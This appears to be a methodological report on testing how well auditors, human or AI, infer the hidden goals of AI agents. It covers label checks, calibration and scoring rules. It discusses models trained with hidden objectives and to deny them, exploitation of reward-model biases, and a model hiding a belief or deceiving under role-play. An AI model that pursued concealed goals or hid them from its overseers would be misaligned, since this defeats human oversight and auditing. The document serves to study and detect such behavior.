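The most basic check compares a trained agent with the same model before training. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for all 56 AuditBench models. For each one, they generated 50 scenarios meant to bring out its hidden behavior. Another model held a short conversation with it in each scenario, and a classifier scored how strongly the behavior appeared, on a scale up to 10. They measured the strength of the behavior as the share of scenarios that scored at least 5. Every model showed its behavior more strongly than the original Llama 3.3 did, even after being trained not to confess.

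The comparison with the original model is essential because an ordinary model may also flatter a user or invent a citation. Fifty scenarios are enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. If a model's true rate is 30%, the measured rate will fall between about 17% and 43% in 19 tests out of 20.

This check shows that training changed the models in the intended direction, but it can't identify what they learned. The scenarios came from the same automated pipeline as the training demonstrations, so they resembled situations the models had practiced in. This is true even for the models that learned their behavior from documents, because their later training against confession included 1,000 demonstrations. The check also left out scenarios where the behavior should not appear. The model trained to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback would have scored just as well if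 it had praised everyone. Confirming a conditional goal therefore requires testing both scenarios where the condition holds and scenarios where it doesn't.

### Separating the goal from its closest rival

The next check puts the agent in situations that were absent from training, chosen so that the intended goal and the most plausible alternative lead to different behavior. For Anthropic's chatbot, the alternative was that it had only learned the 47 habits it practiced. The researchers gave it ordinary requests and had another model judge which biases could apply to each response and which ones the response exploited. For each bias, they calculated

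exploitation rate = responses that exploit the bias / responses where the bias could apply.

| Stage of training | 47 practiced biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the demonstrations | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The rate for the held-out biases rose from 17% to 45%, although training never rewarded the model for exploiting them. One of them was a supposed preference for legal answers that end by urging the user to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime. The held-out biases ended with a higher rate than the practiced ones, but that difference may mean little, because one or two easy biases can shift an average of five. The increase itself is better supported, because the researchers got similar results when they held out two other sets of five. When they skipped the documents,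 the model showed far less of this behavior, so the behavior depended on what the model had learned about reward models.

A second test used reward-model biases that the model had never encountered. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had an odd preference, such as for blocks of computer code. They then asked the model about an unrelated article and checked whether its answer contained a needless code block. A fixed set of habits would not explain such an addition, but general suggestibility could, so the researchers also tried articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers, and subtracted the rate at which the model catered to those. The difference was close to zero for the original model and for the one trained only on documents, and it grew during the later training.

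The experimenter could test the shopping assistant in a similar way, by adding a news item about the brand's new range of lamps to its prompt in some conversations and the same item about a competitor's lamps in others. An assistant that promotes the brand should recommend the brand's lamps more often after the item about the brand, while one that has only learned to praise the brand's kettles should not. If it recommends whichever lamps are in the news, it favors new products.

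### Searching for side effects

To look for unplanned side effects, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for oddities unrelated to the planted behaviors. They could reliably reproduce only one, the KTO models' tendency to make up the user's reply. Before retraining, the worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of responses to a set of test prompts. After retraining, the detector flagged 0.6% of responses, all false alarms. They sampled about 17,000 more responses to try to reproduce the other oddities, but each appeared less than 1% of the time.

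Sheshadri and colleagues then examined three of the retrained models more closely. These kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests, but their answers sometimes included tangents or made-up facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed subtler changes. Training had a different side effect on Anthropic's chatbot, which treated 2025 as the current year because many of its training documents were set then. Two of the auditing teams spent time investigating this.

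These side effects can mislead an attributor even though none of them is a goal. A side effect that matches another entry on the hypothesis list also makes the label wrong. Suppose training an assistant to promote the brand also makes it cut conversations short. The correct answer is then partly B and partly S, and an attributor who gives S a high probability has noticed something true. The experimenter should measure every agent, not only the clean controls, for every goal on the list to find such cases.

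### Why examples of deception are hard to certify

All these checks infer the goal from behavior, and Smith and colleagues doubt that this is enough to certify an example of strategic deception, partly because the model may be role-playing. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt that casts it as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini insisted that all was well, which the test's rules count as dishonest, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. Models in this kind of scenario almost always dropped the character when told to stop role-playing. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to this identity under ordinary questioning. Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't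 lying.

When a model has been trained to hide a belief, experimenters can no longer confirm that it has the belief by asking it. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can settle the matter if the model openly states there that it intends to deceive. But an experimenter who relied on these statements alone would label as honest every model that deceives without stating its intention. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may tailor its advice to a woman, even if it has learned never to reveal the belief.

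Most goals have this advantage. An assistant can deny that it promotes a brand, but to promote the brand it must sometimes recommend it, and the experimenter can count the recommendations. The argument is therefore weaker for an ordinary goal than for deception. It still applies fully to a goal that the agent would act on only when it believed nobody was watching, because the experimenter would first have to establish what the agent believed.

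Role-play is also a problem for ordinary goals. The hidden behaviors of the AuditBench models belong to the character PRISM-4. The experimenter should therefore run the checks with the same system prompt that the attributor's sessions will use, and include that prompt in the label. It is also worth repeating the checks after telling the model that it can stop role-playing. If an assistant then stops preferring the brand, a more accurate label would be "plays a brand promoter when asked to."

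### What wrong labels do to a calibration test

Some wrong labels will survive these checks. Suppose that a share e of the yes/no labels is flipped at random, and consider all the agents for which a calibrated attributor gives the goal a probability of p. A share p of these agents have the goal, and the answer key correctly credits a fraction 1 − e of them with it. The remaining share, 1 − p, do not have the goal, but the key wrongly credits a fraction e of them. The observed frequency is therefore

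p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p).

With e = 0.1, goals to which the attributor correctly assigns 95% probability appear to be present 86% of the time, and those to which it correctly assigns 5% appear to be present 14% of the time. Goals assigned 50% are unaffected. The other frequencies move toward 50%, which is the pattern an overconfident attributor produces, so an experimenter who trusted the labels would make a well-calibrated attributor less certain.

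If e were known, the experimenter could reverse the calculation with p = (observed − e)/(1 − 2e). In practice they would have to estimate e, for instance by testing a random sample of agents much more thoroughly. If they rechecked 50 agents and found five wrong labels, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. An observed 86% would correct to 89% at the low end and to more than 100%, which is impossible, at the high end. The effort is better spent correcting the labels than estimating e.

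Training errors are also unlikely to be symmetrical, since training probably fails to implant an objective more often than a clean control acquires it by accident. Suppose an experimenter trains 50 of 100 assistants to promote the brand, and the training fails in ten of them. Then 60 assistants lack the goal, but the answer key lists ten of those as promoters. If these ten look just like the controls, a calibrated attributor who gives the goal 5% will see an observed frequency of 0.05 + 0.95 × 10/60, or about 21%. At 95%, the observed frequency is still about 96%. The wrong labels again make a calibrated attributor look miscalibrated, in this case far too ready to rule the goal out.

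Dropping or retraining every agent that fails its checks can make the test too easy. If only the assistants that promote the brand most blatantly pass, the attributor is never tested on a subtle one. The experimenter should set the pass mark before seeing any of the attributor's probabilities and report how many agents of each kind failed.

### Labels for partial uptake

Many agents will only partly acquire the objective they were given. Anthropic's chatbot exploited the held-out biases in 45% of the cases where they applied, compared with 17% for the original model. One way to measure the uptake is as a share of the possible increase, (0.45 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17), or about a third. It seems wrong to call this a failure, but "pursues high reward-model scores" is also a generous description of a model that exploits the biases in fewer than half of the cases where they apply.

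A cutoff turns such measurements back into yes/no labels, but for agents close to the cutoff, the label will depend largely on which scenarios the experimenter happened to test. The attributor could instead state the probability that the assistant will recommend the brand in a new conversation, drawn at random from a set the experimenter has prepared. The answer is then yes or no, even for an assistant that favors the brand only some of the time. This would satisfy an instrumentalist, but a realist would also want to know the goal.

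The experimenter could also give the label a probability. If the checks leave them 80% sure that an assistant promotes the brand, they can count it as 0.8 of a promoter when calculating the observed frequency. This works when the experimenter doubts whether the goal is present, but not when the goal is weak, because an assistant that is certain to push the brand in half of its conversations is different from one that has a 50% chance of being a promoter. The method also requires the experimenter's own probabilities to be calibrated.

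## Turning a judgment about goals into a probability that can be scored

Once the labels are settled, the experimenter has to decide what to ask the attributor. A judgment like "It's probably pushing the brand" can be scored only if "probably" is replaced with a number and "pushing the brand" with a statement that can be judged true or false from the record. The experimenter should write down that statement, and the rule for deciding whether it is true, before anyone answers.

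Which statements get checked must not depend on the answers either. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies language models that report how strongly various factors influenced their output. It shows that a penalty designed to make honest reporting the best strategy can fail if the reports affect which factors get checked. Suppose the experimenter consults the record only for goals that received at least 50%. An attributor who thinks B has a 55% chance can report 49% and avoid the risk of a penalty. Checking every candidate for every agent removes this incentive to underreport.

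### One list or several questions

The list of U, B and S treats the three goals as mutually exclusive, which is reasonable if the experimenter implants at most one objective in each assistant. But an assistant could both promote the brand and cut conversations short. The experimenter could add "B and S" to the list, but the number of combinations grows quickly. AuditBench's 14 behaviors have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations.

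The alternative is to ask a separate yes/no question about each goal, so the probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. This is easier to answer but loses some information. An attributor who gives 50% to B and 50% to S may think the assistant has exactly one of these goals, or that it has both or neither. The attributor also needs to know which format applies. If the goals are exclusive and the answers add up to 150%, the experimenter should return them for correction, because dividing everything by 1.5 would produce numbers the attributor never endorsed.

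Candidate goals that are treated as mutually exclusive must not overlap. "Promotes the brand" and "promotes the brand's kettles" can't both be on the list, because an assistant that promotes the kettles also promotes the brand. The experimenter can instead ask how likely the assistant is to promote the brand and, if it does, how likely it is to promote only the kettles. An attributor who answers 80% and 50% has given the narrow goal a probability of 40%.

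The answers can also depend on how finely the list divides a goal. With the original list, an attributor who initially considers all candidates equally likely assigns B a probability of one third. If the experimenter splits B into separate entries for kettles, toasters and irons, the same attributor initially assigns brand promotion a total of three fifths, although the assistants have not changed. The experimenter can prevent this by disclosing the base rate of each entry.

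### When the true goal is not on the list

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer the beliefs, desires and destinations of simulated pedestrians from their routes. They explicitly assume that the possible mental states are fixed and known. There are 24 destinations in six categories, and the network can't infer a goal outside this set. The assumption holds because they built the simulation. An experimenter who builds test agents can also make it hold for them, but nobody can guarantee it for a target system.

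Suppose a shopping assistant's real goal is to sell high-margin products. It often recommends the favored brand, whose margins are high, but sometimes recommends an expensive rival. The second column of the table gives made-up probabilities of such transcripts under each goal. The third column follows from Bayes' rule if U, B and S start out equally likely.

| Goal | Probability of the transcripts | Closed list | With "none of these" |
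|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the user (U) | 0.001 | 9% | 4% |
| Promote the brand (B) | 0.01 | 90% | 36% |
| Keep conversations short (S) | 0.0001 | 1% | less than 1% |
| None of these | 0.05 | – | 60% |

On the closed list, B gets 90% because it explains the transcripts ten times better than U does, though still badly. All three goals on the list are wrong, but their probabilities still have to add up to 1. The last column adds a "none of these" entry with a starting probability of 10%, leaving 30% for each of the three goals, and the new entry ends up with 60%.

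The 0.05 on "none of these" is harder to set well than the other probabilities, because that entry makes no definite prediction and the attributor has to guess how probable the transcripts would be under goals that nobody has listed. The experimenter should test it by implanting goals left off the list. For example, a fifth of the assistants could each have an objective drawn from a pool that includes selling high-margin products, clearing old stock and collecting email addresses. If the attributor is calibrated, about 60% of the attributions that give "none of these" a probability of 60% should concern assistants from this fifth. The pool needs a variety of goals, because attributors who get feedback would learn to recognize a single unlisted one. "None of these" is also separate from the entry for clean controls, since an assistant trained to sell high-margin products does have an implanted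 objective.

In a simpler test, which needs no new agents, the experimenter removes a goal from the list and asks again about the same transcripts. Suppose an attributor gave B 60%, U 30%, S 5% and "none of these" 5%. With B removed, "none of these" now includes B, so it should rise to 65% while U and S stay the same. If U rises to 70%, the attributor is treating the list as complete. An AI attributor can answer each version with no memory of the other, but human attributors would have to be split into two groups.

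Neither test shows how much probability an attributor should give the entry for a target system. The experimenter chose how many assistants would have an unlisted goal, and an attributor who is calibrated when a fifth of them do may be poorly calibrated when half do.

### Goals that the evidence can't separate

Even a complete list can contain goals that no attributor could tell apart. Ng and Russell's theorem implies that infinitely many reward functions are consistent with one policy in one environment. Some pairs of reward functions even produce the same optimal behavior in every environment, though their verbal descriptions differ.

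One way to construct such a pair is called potential shaping. Take a reward R for moving from state s to state s′, choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a conversation that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the added terms is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero when a conversation ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the conversation started but not on anything the agent does, so the best actions under R and R′ are the same.

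For the shopping assistant, let R be one point for selling a suitable product, let Φ be the number of facts the assistant has learned about the user, and set γ to 1. Under R′ the assistant also earns a point for each fact, but loses all these points when the conversation ends. If it plans well, it asks exactly the same questions as an assistant with R, even though an observer who could read R′ might call it curious about its users. An assistant that looked only one step ahead would behave differently, because it would seek the points without foreseeing the loss, so which goals are equivalent depends on how competent the agent is.

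It would be unfair to penalize an attributor for failing to separate goals like these. Let two goals g and h belong to the same class if

P(o | g) = P(o | h)

for every observation o that the rules of the test permit. The experimenter then adds up the attributor's probabilities within each class and scores the total. If attributors may read only conversations about kettles, and the favored brand makes the best kettle, U and B may form one class. An attributor who gave them 70% and 20% has given the class 90%. How the attributor divided the 90% can reflect only what they assumed about the base rates, since the transcripts contain no evidence on the matter. If attributors may ask their own questions, they can ask about a product where the brand is poor value, and the class splits in two.

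Access to a model's internals can also split a class. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) worked with language models that were each fine-tuned to hint at one of 20 secret words without ever writing it. The attributor was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in words. Without the activations, the oracle's input would have been the same for all 20 words, so they would have formed a single class and no method could have been right more than one time in twenty.

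Nobody can calculate P(o | g) exactly for language models, but the experimenter can instead train a classifier on labeled transcripts from agents with two different goals. If the classifier can't sort new transcripts by goal better than chance, the two goals count as one class unless a better classifier can separate them.

Asking the attributor to predict behavior in a new situation, as suggested earlier for agents with a weak goal, also avoids the need for classes. The prediction follows from the probabilities for the goals:

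P(action) = Σ P(goal) × P(action | goal).

Suppose the next customer wants a blender and the brand's blender is poor value. The attributor thinks the assistant would recommend it with probability 0.05 under U, 0.9 under B and 0.3 under S. With probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% on those goals, the predicted probability of a recommendation is (0.7 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.3), or about 25%. The experimenter can then run the conversation and check whether the assistant recommends the blender. The test only works in situations where the goals lead to different actions, as they do here. Even then, a bad prediction could mean that the attributor misjudged the goal or what an assistant with that goal would do.

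### Asking people

Human attributors should give numbers, because "likely" may mean 60% to one person and 90% to another. Each should answer alone before any discussion. If the listed goals are mutually exclusive, the form can show a running total so that people notice when their answers don't add up to 100%. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors attached a probability to each flaw they suspected in a research project. The median was only slightly higher for suspicions that matched a planted flaw (30%) than for those that did not (20%).

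### Asking language models

Asking a language model for a percentage, the most obvious way to get a probability from it, produced useless numbers when Torrielli and colleagues tried it with four oracles in 6,000 trials each. One oracle wrote 100 almost every time, although it named the right secret word in only 22% of trials. Another gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right. Across the four oracles, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 56 to 78 percentage points.

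Repeated sampling worked much better than stated confidence. Torrielli and colleagues asked each oracle the same question twenty times, with some randomness in how it generated its answers, and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. In two trials on a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence both times, although one answer was wrong. Repeated sampling gave 75% to the correct answer and 10% to the incorrect one. At a standard level of randomness, the average gap fell to between 6 and 18 points.

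That share measures how consistently an attributor answers, which can differ from how often it is right. An attributor that makes the same mistake every time would have a share of 100%. The gap between the two also depends on the level of randomness. For one oracle, it was 33 points at low randomness and 6 points at the standard level. The researchers found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good setting.

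When an attributor investigates an agent before answering, the experimenter has to choose whether to repeat only the final judgment or the whole investigation. Repeating the judgment on a fixed set of transcripts shows how the attributor reads that evidence. Repeating the whole investigation, as in AuditBench, also introduces variation in what evidence the attributor finds. If the attributor names the correct behavior in four of 16 runs, it may have been unsure each time, or it may have been certain in the four runs where it happened to ask the right question.

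The best method in the secret-word experiments was to give the oracle the list of 20 words, calculate the probability it assigned to each word as an answer, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. This raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65% and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. When the oracle answered in free text, nearly all its wrong answers named none of the 20 words, and they were often a generic word such as "secret" or "password". The correct word was always on the list, so the experiments don't show what happens when it is missing. The method also requires the model's output probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their strongest models.

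Stated percentages do better in some other settings. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 stated probabilities across the whole range, and its more confident answers were more often correct. But five of the models scored worse than guessing at random and always stating 25%. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

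Judging another agent is more like auditing its work than like answering quiz questions. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) showed five models a task and a screenshot of the computer after an AI agent had attempted it, and asked for the probability that the agent had succeeded. The stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave more reliable probabilities, while the open-source models tended to be overconfident on the harder sets of tasks. Some models with similar accuracy gave probabilities of considerably different quality. These models are old, and the screen often shows whether a task is finished but does not show an agent's goal.

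*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) had a language model play a game with hidden information and state its belief about the hidden part separately from its move. When the model captured a piece with high stated confidence, its belief was correct in only 1 of 62 cases. Four other configurations showed a weaker form of the same pattern. A model could still win with false beliefs, so its game results alone would not have revealed the problem. An attributor who recommends removing an assistant should likewise state a probability for the assistant's goal separately from the recommendation.

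*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of an on-device language model, also found that agreement across repeated answers revealed errors that confidence measured from a single answer did not. Repeated sampling is therefore a sensible default for a model that has to answer in free text. However, none of these experiments tested judgments about goals, and the quality of stated percentages varied greatly between models. The experimenter should therefore treat the model, its prompt and its method of giving probabilities as one attributor and test them together.

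The rules also have to cover missing answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random answer at 25%, because leaving refusals out would have inflated the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. In a test with a disclosed base rate, a refusal could count as a report of that base rate.

### Reading a detector's score

Some attributors are programs that output a score. A score of 0.9 looks like a probability but may only mean that the program ranked the agent as more suspicious than one that scored 0.8. For this reason, *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses small classifiers to detect faulty reasoning from a language model's internal signals, reports no measure of calibration. Its results depend only on the order of the scores. The training also gave extra weight to the rarer class, which shifts the scores away from real frequencies.

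The base rate matters too. If a program learned from equal numbers of brand promoters and other assistants, its probability of 0.9 may be accurate for that mixture. But if only one assistant in twenty promotes the brand, the correct probability given the same evidence is about 0.32.

Other detectors output a log-likelihood ratio Λ, the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If Λ is accurate and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of the first is

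1 / (1 + e^(−Λ)),

so a Λ of 2 means 88%. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) tests whether its detector's scores can be read in this way, instead of assuming it. The danger lies in adding up scores from many answers. Thirty answers with a Λ of 0.2 each add up to 6, or 99.8%. If all thirty answers repeat the same phrase, most of that certainty comes from counting one clue thirty times.

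### Free-text answers

A list of goals also gives the attributor hints. Someone who would never have thought of high margins may look for them after seeing them on the list. To test whether an attributor can name the right goal unaided, the experimenter has to accept free-text answers, and then somebody has to decide whether each answer matches the record.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues instruct the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to accept a guess only if it strongly implies the implanted behavior. An investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses matches, so the score measures success, not calibration. Suppose one investigator makes ten different guesses, each with a 6% chance of being right, and only one can be right. Another makes one guess with a 60% chance and nine with no chance. Both succeed 60% of the time, but a shop could act on the second investigator's best guess and could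 do little with any of the first's.

The benchmark would need only a few changes to become a calibration test. The investigator would see the judge's matching rule and give each guess a probability of matching the record under that rule. It would also give a probability that none of its guesses match and a probability that there is no implanted objective. The judge would then compare each guess with the record separately, without seeing its probability. Two guesses, such as "flatters the user" and "agrees with the user's mistakes", may both match, so it is safer to treat each guess as a separate yes/no question than to make the probabilities add up to 1.

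Because the attributor chooses its guesses, it also chooses some of the questions it is scored on. It could improve its apparent calibration by adding absurd guesses at 1%, since nearly all of them would be wrong, as that probability implies. It could also make vague guesses that are almost certain to be right, such as "is sometimes biased". AuditBench instructs its judge to reject vague guesses and its investigator to describe each behavior as narrowly as possible. To measure calibration, the experimenter can also score only the guess with the highest probability, or follow the free-text round with the same fixed list for every attributor.

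### Measuring the judge's errors

Torrielli and colleagues avoided the matching problem by choosing a task with one-word answers, and passed over another task because a language model would have had to grade it. Goals can rarely be described in one word, so the experimenter usually needs a judge and has to find out how often it is wrong.

Suppose the judge has compared 1,000 guesses with the record and marked 100 of them as matches. A random sample of the guesses would contain few matches, so two people recheck all 100 matches and a random 100 of the 900 rejections, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find that 90 of the matches are correct and that 5 of the 100 rejections should have been matches. At that rate, the judge wrongly rejected about 45 of the 900. There were therefore about 135 true matches, and the judge missed about a third of them, even though about 95% of its rejections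 were correct.

Let b be the share of true matches that the judge misses and a the share of wrong guesses that it accepts. Here b is 45/135, or 33%, and a is 10/865, or 1.2%. Among guesses to which a calibrated attributor gives probability p, the judge will declare a match with frequency

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

At p = 60% this is about 40%, so the judge's mistakes make the attributor look badly overconfident. Small values of a have a larger effect under AuditBench's rule that any match counts. If the judge made this error independently for each guess, ten wrong guesses would produce at least one match in 11% of audits.

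The estimate of b is rough, since it depends on five errors in a sample of 100, and the judge may do worse on some goals than on others. The experimenter can get many more wrong guesses by pairing each guess with the record of a different agent. Almost every match the judge reports for these pairs is false, except where the two agents' goals overlap. To test for missed matches, people can rewrite the recorded goals in their own words and check whether the judge still matches them to the originals. Where the two human checkers disagree, the matching rule is probably unclear, and the experimenter should rewrite it before giving it to any attributor.

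## Scoring the probabilities

Each attribution now consists of a stated probability and a recorded answer. A scoring rule turns the two into a number, and the attributor's score is the average of these numbers over all the test agents. The rules in this section are penalties, so a lower score is better.

Take the yes/no question of whether a shopping assistant promotes the brand. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the assistant is a promoter and 0 if it is not. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference

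(p − y)².

The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the attributor gave to the correct answer:

−ln p if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0.

If an attributor assigns an 80% probability to an assistant being a promoter and it is one, the Brier penalty is 0.04 and the log penalty is 0.22. If it isn't, the penalties are 0.64 and 1.61. Machine learning researchers call the average log penalty cross-entropy and measure it in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when the base is 2.

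### Why honest reporting costs least

Suppose the attributor believes that the chance of a promoter is q but is free to state any p. The Brier penalty they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p = q, so the attributor does best by stating what they believe. For the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is

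(p − q) / [p(1 − p)],

which is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is again at p = q. A rule with this property is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, develop the general theory and call propriety essential to any evaluation of forecasts.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules do not reward attributors for reporting what they believe. If the penalty is the plain difference |p − y|, an attributor who believes that q is 70% expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%, so the rule rewards overconfidence.

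By the same algebra, stating a probability that is 0.1 too high or too low adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, whatever the true probability is. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, describes this penalty as almost nonexistent. Chance variation in which agents the test includes can therefore hide moderate miscalibration.

### Scoring a list of goals

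When the attributor spreads probability over several goals, let p_j be the probability of goal j and let i be the correct goal. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the goals,

(1 − p_i)² + Σ p_j² (summing over every j other than i),

and the log score is −ln p_i. Both are still strictly proper. On a list of two goals, the Brier sum is twice the yes/no version, so an even split costs 0.5 in one form and 0.25 in the other. Anyone comparing published scores should check which form they use.

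Suppose that among assistants with a certain kind of transcript, 70% serve the user (U), 20% promote the brand (B) and 10% keep conversations short (S). For these transcripts, one attributor assigns U, B and S probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another assigns them 90%, 8% and 2%.

| Correct goal | Brier, 70/20/10 | Brier, 90/8/2 | Log, 70/20/10 | Log, 90/8/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (70% of cases) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
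| B (20%) | 1.14 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 2.53 |
| S (10%) | 1.34 | 1.78 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The overconfident attributor gets the lower penalty in seven cases out of ten, but its average penalty is still higher because it does so much worse in the other three. A small test may include too few of those cases to show this. With ten assistants, the overconfident attributor has about a 28% chance of getting the better Brier score, compared with about 1% with a hundred.

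### Separating calibration from the total

A total score mixes calibration with discrimination. Suppose Ruth and Omar each judge the same 100 assistants, half of which promote the brand. Ruth gives 90% to fifty assistants, 40 of which are promoters, and 10% to the other fifty, 10 of which are promoters. Omar gives 60% to fifty assistants, 30 of which are promoters, and 40% to the other fifty, 20 of which are promoters. Omar is perfectly calibrated and Ruth is overconfident, yet Ruth has the better Brier score, 0.17 to Omar's 0.24.

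In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the components. Group the attributions by stated probability. Let P_k be the probability stated in group k, f_k the share of that group in which the attribution is true, n_k the size of the group, N the total number of attributions and f the share that is true overall. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty,

where

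- miscalibration = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − f_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f)²
- uncertainty = f(1 − f).

Resolution measures discrimination, so it is large when the groups differ greatly in how often the goal is present. Uncertainty depends only on the set of agents.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.01 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.24 |

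Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows that scoring three sets of probabilities gives the same numbers as Murphy's long derivation. Ruth's own probabilities score 0.17. Replacing her 90% and 10% with the observed frequencies, 80% and 20%, lowers the score to 0.16, and the 0.01 difference is her miscalibration. Assigning every assistant the base rate of 50% gives a score of 0.25, which is the uncertainty. The difference between 0.25 and 0.16 is her resolution.

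The same method works for other scores. Ruth's log score is 0.54 and falls to 0.50 after the replacement, so miscalibration accounts for 0.04 of it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score can be split into terms of this kind.

The split matters in practice because Ruth's fault is easy to repair and Omar's isn't. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, note that a statistical correction can always fix miscalibration but can't improve resolution. A shop that knew Ruth's record could read her 90% as 80% and would then have much better information than Omar can give it, but a shop without the record would take her 90% at face value.

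Murphy's formula needs several attributions at each stated probability. If every value occurs only once, each f_k is either 0 or 1, and the formula counts the entire Brier score as miscalibration. Experimenters usually avoid this by grouping similar probabilities, as they do for the binned calibration error, but the result then depends on how they choose the groups.

The uncertainty term also explains why scores from different sets of agents are hard to compare. If one assistant in ten is a promoter, an attributor who says 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09. That is better than Ruth's 0.17, even though this attributor has not told any two assistants apart. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population.

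A skill score, which measures the improvement over always stating the base rate, removes part of the problem. Ruth's is 1 − 0.17/0.25 = 0.32, and the attributor who always says 10% gets zero. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. In Murphy's analysis of the Brier version, the advantage of misreporting did become negligible as the number of forecasts grew. It is still safer to reward attributors on the plain score and use the skill score only for reporting.

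### Rare goals and extreme probabilities

The Brier and log scores differ most near 0 and 1. An attributor who gives the correct goal a probability of zero receives an infinite log penalty, which makes the average infinite regardless of the scores on other agents. The worst possible Brier penalty is 1 for a yes/no question and 2 for a list of candidate goals.

Suppose one assistant in a hundred has the goal of passing customer data to a competitor. An attributor who can't tell which one it is should give this goal a probability of 1% for each assistant, but gives it 0.01% instead. This mistake adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score and 0.036 to the expected log score. Saying 60% where 50% is correct adds 0.01 to the Brier score and 0.02 to the log score. The error about the data leak therefore counts a hundred times less than the error in the middle of the scale under the Brier score, but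 almost twice as much under the log score.

Gneiting and Raftery discuss a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that explains the difference in terms of decisions. Suppose the shop removes any assistant whose probability of leaking data exceeds a threshold t. If keeping a leaker is 99 times as bad as removing a harmless assistant, the best threshold is 1%. Schervish showed that a proper score for a yes/no question amounts to a weighted sum of the losses at all thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally. The log score gives each threshold a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)], which is about 25 times greater at 1% than at 50%. The log score therefore better reflects the shop's priorities when a goal is rare and dangerous.

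The log score's weakness is that a few cases can dominate it, including cases where the answer key is wrong. If the attributor gives an assistant a 99.9% probability of being a promoter but the record wrongly lists it as a clean control, the log penalty is 6.9. In a test of 100 agents, this one bad label adds 0.07 to the average, more than Ruth's overconfidence did. The same label can add at most 0.01 to the yes/no Brier score.

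Zeros can also come from how the attributor is asked. If its probabilities are calculated from twenty repeated answers, any goal it never names gets 0%, though it may not have ruled that goal out. One remedy is to add one imaginary answer for each goal. With three goals on the list, an unnamed goal then gets 1/23, or about 4%. The experimenter should choose such a rule before the test and treat it as part of the attributor.

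The Brier score also depends on how the attributor divided the remaining probability among the incorrect goals, which the log score ignores. If U is correct, stating 60% for U and 40% for B gives a Brier score of 0.32. Stating 55% for U and dividing the rest equally between B and S gives a better score, 0.30, even though the correct goal received less probability. The statistician José Bernardo argued that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to what actually happened, a view that Gneiting and Raftery regard as open to debate. An experimenter can report both scores but should name the main one in advance, since they may rank two attributors differently.

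### Credit for a nearly right goal

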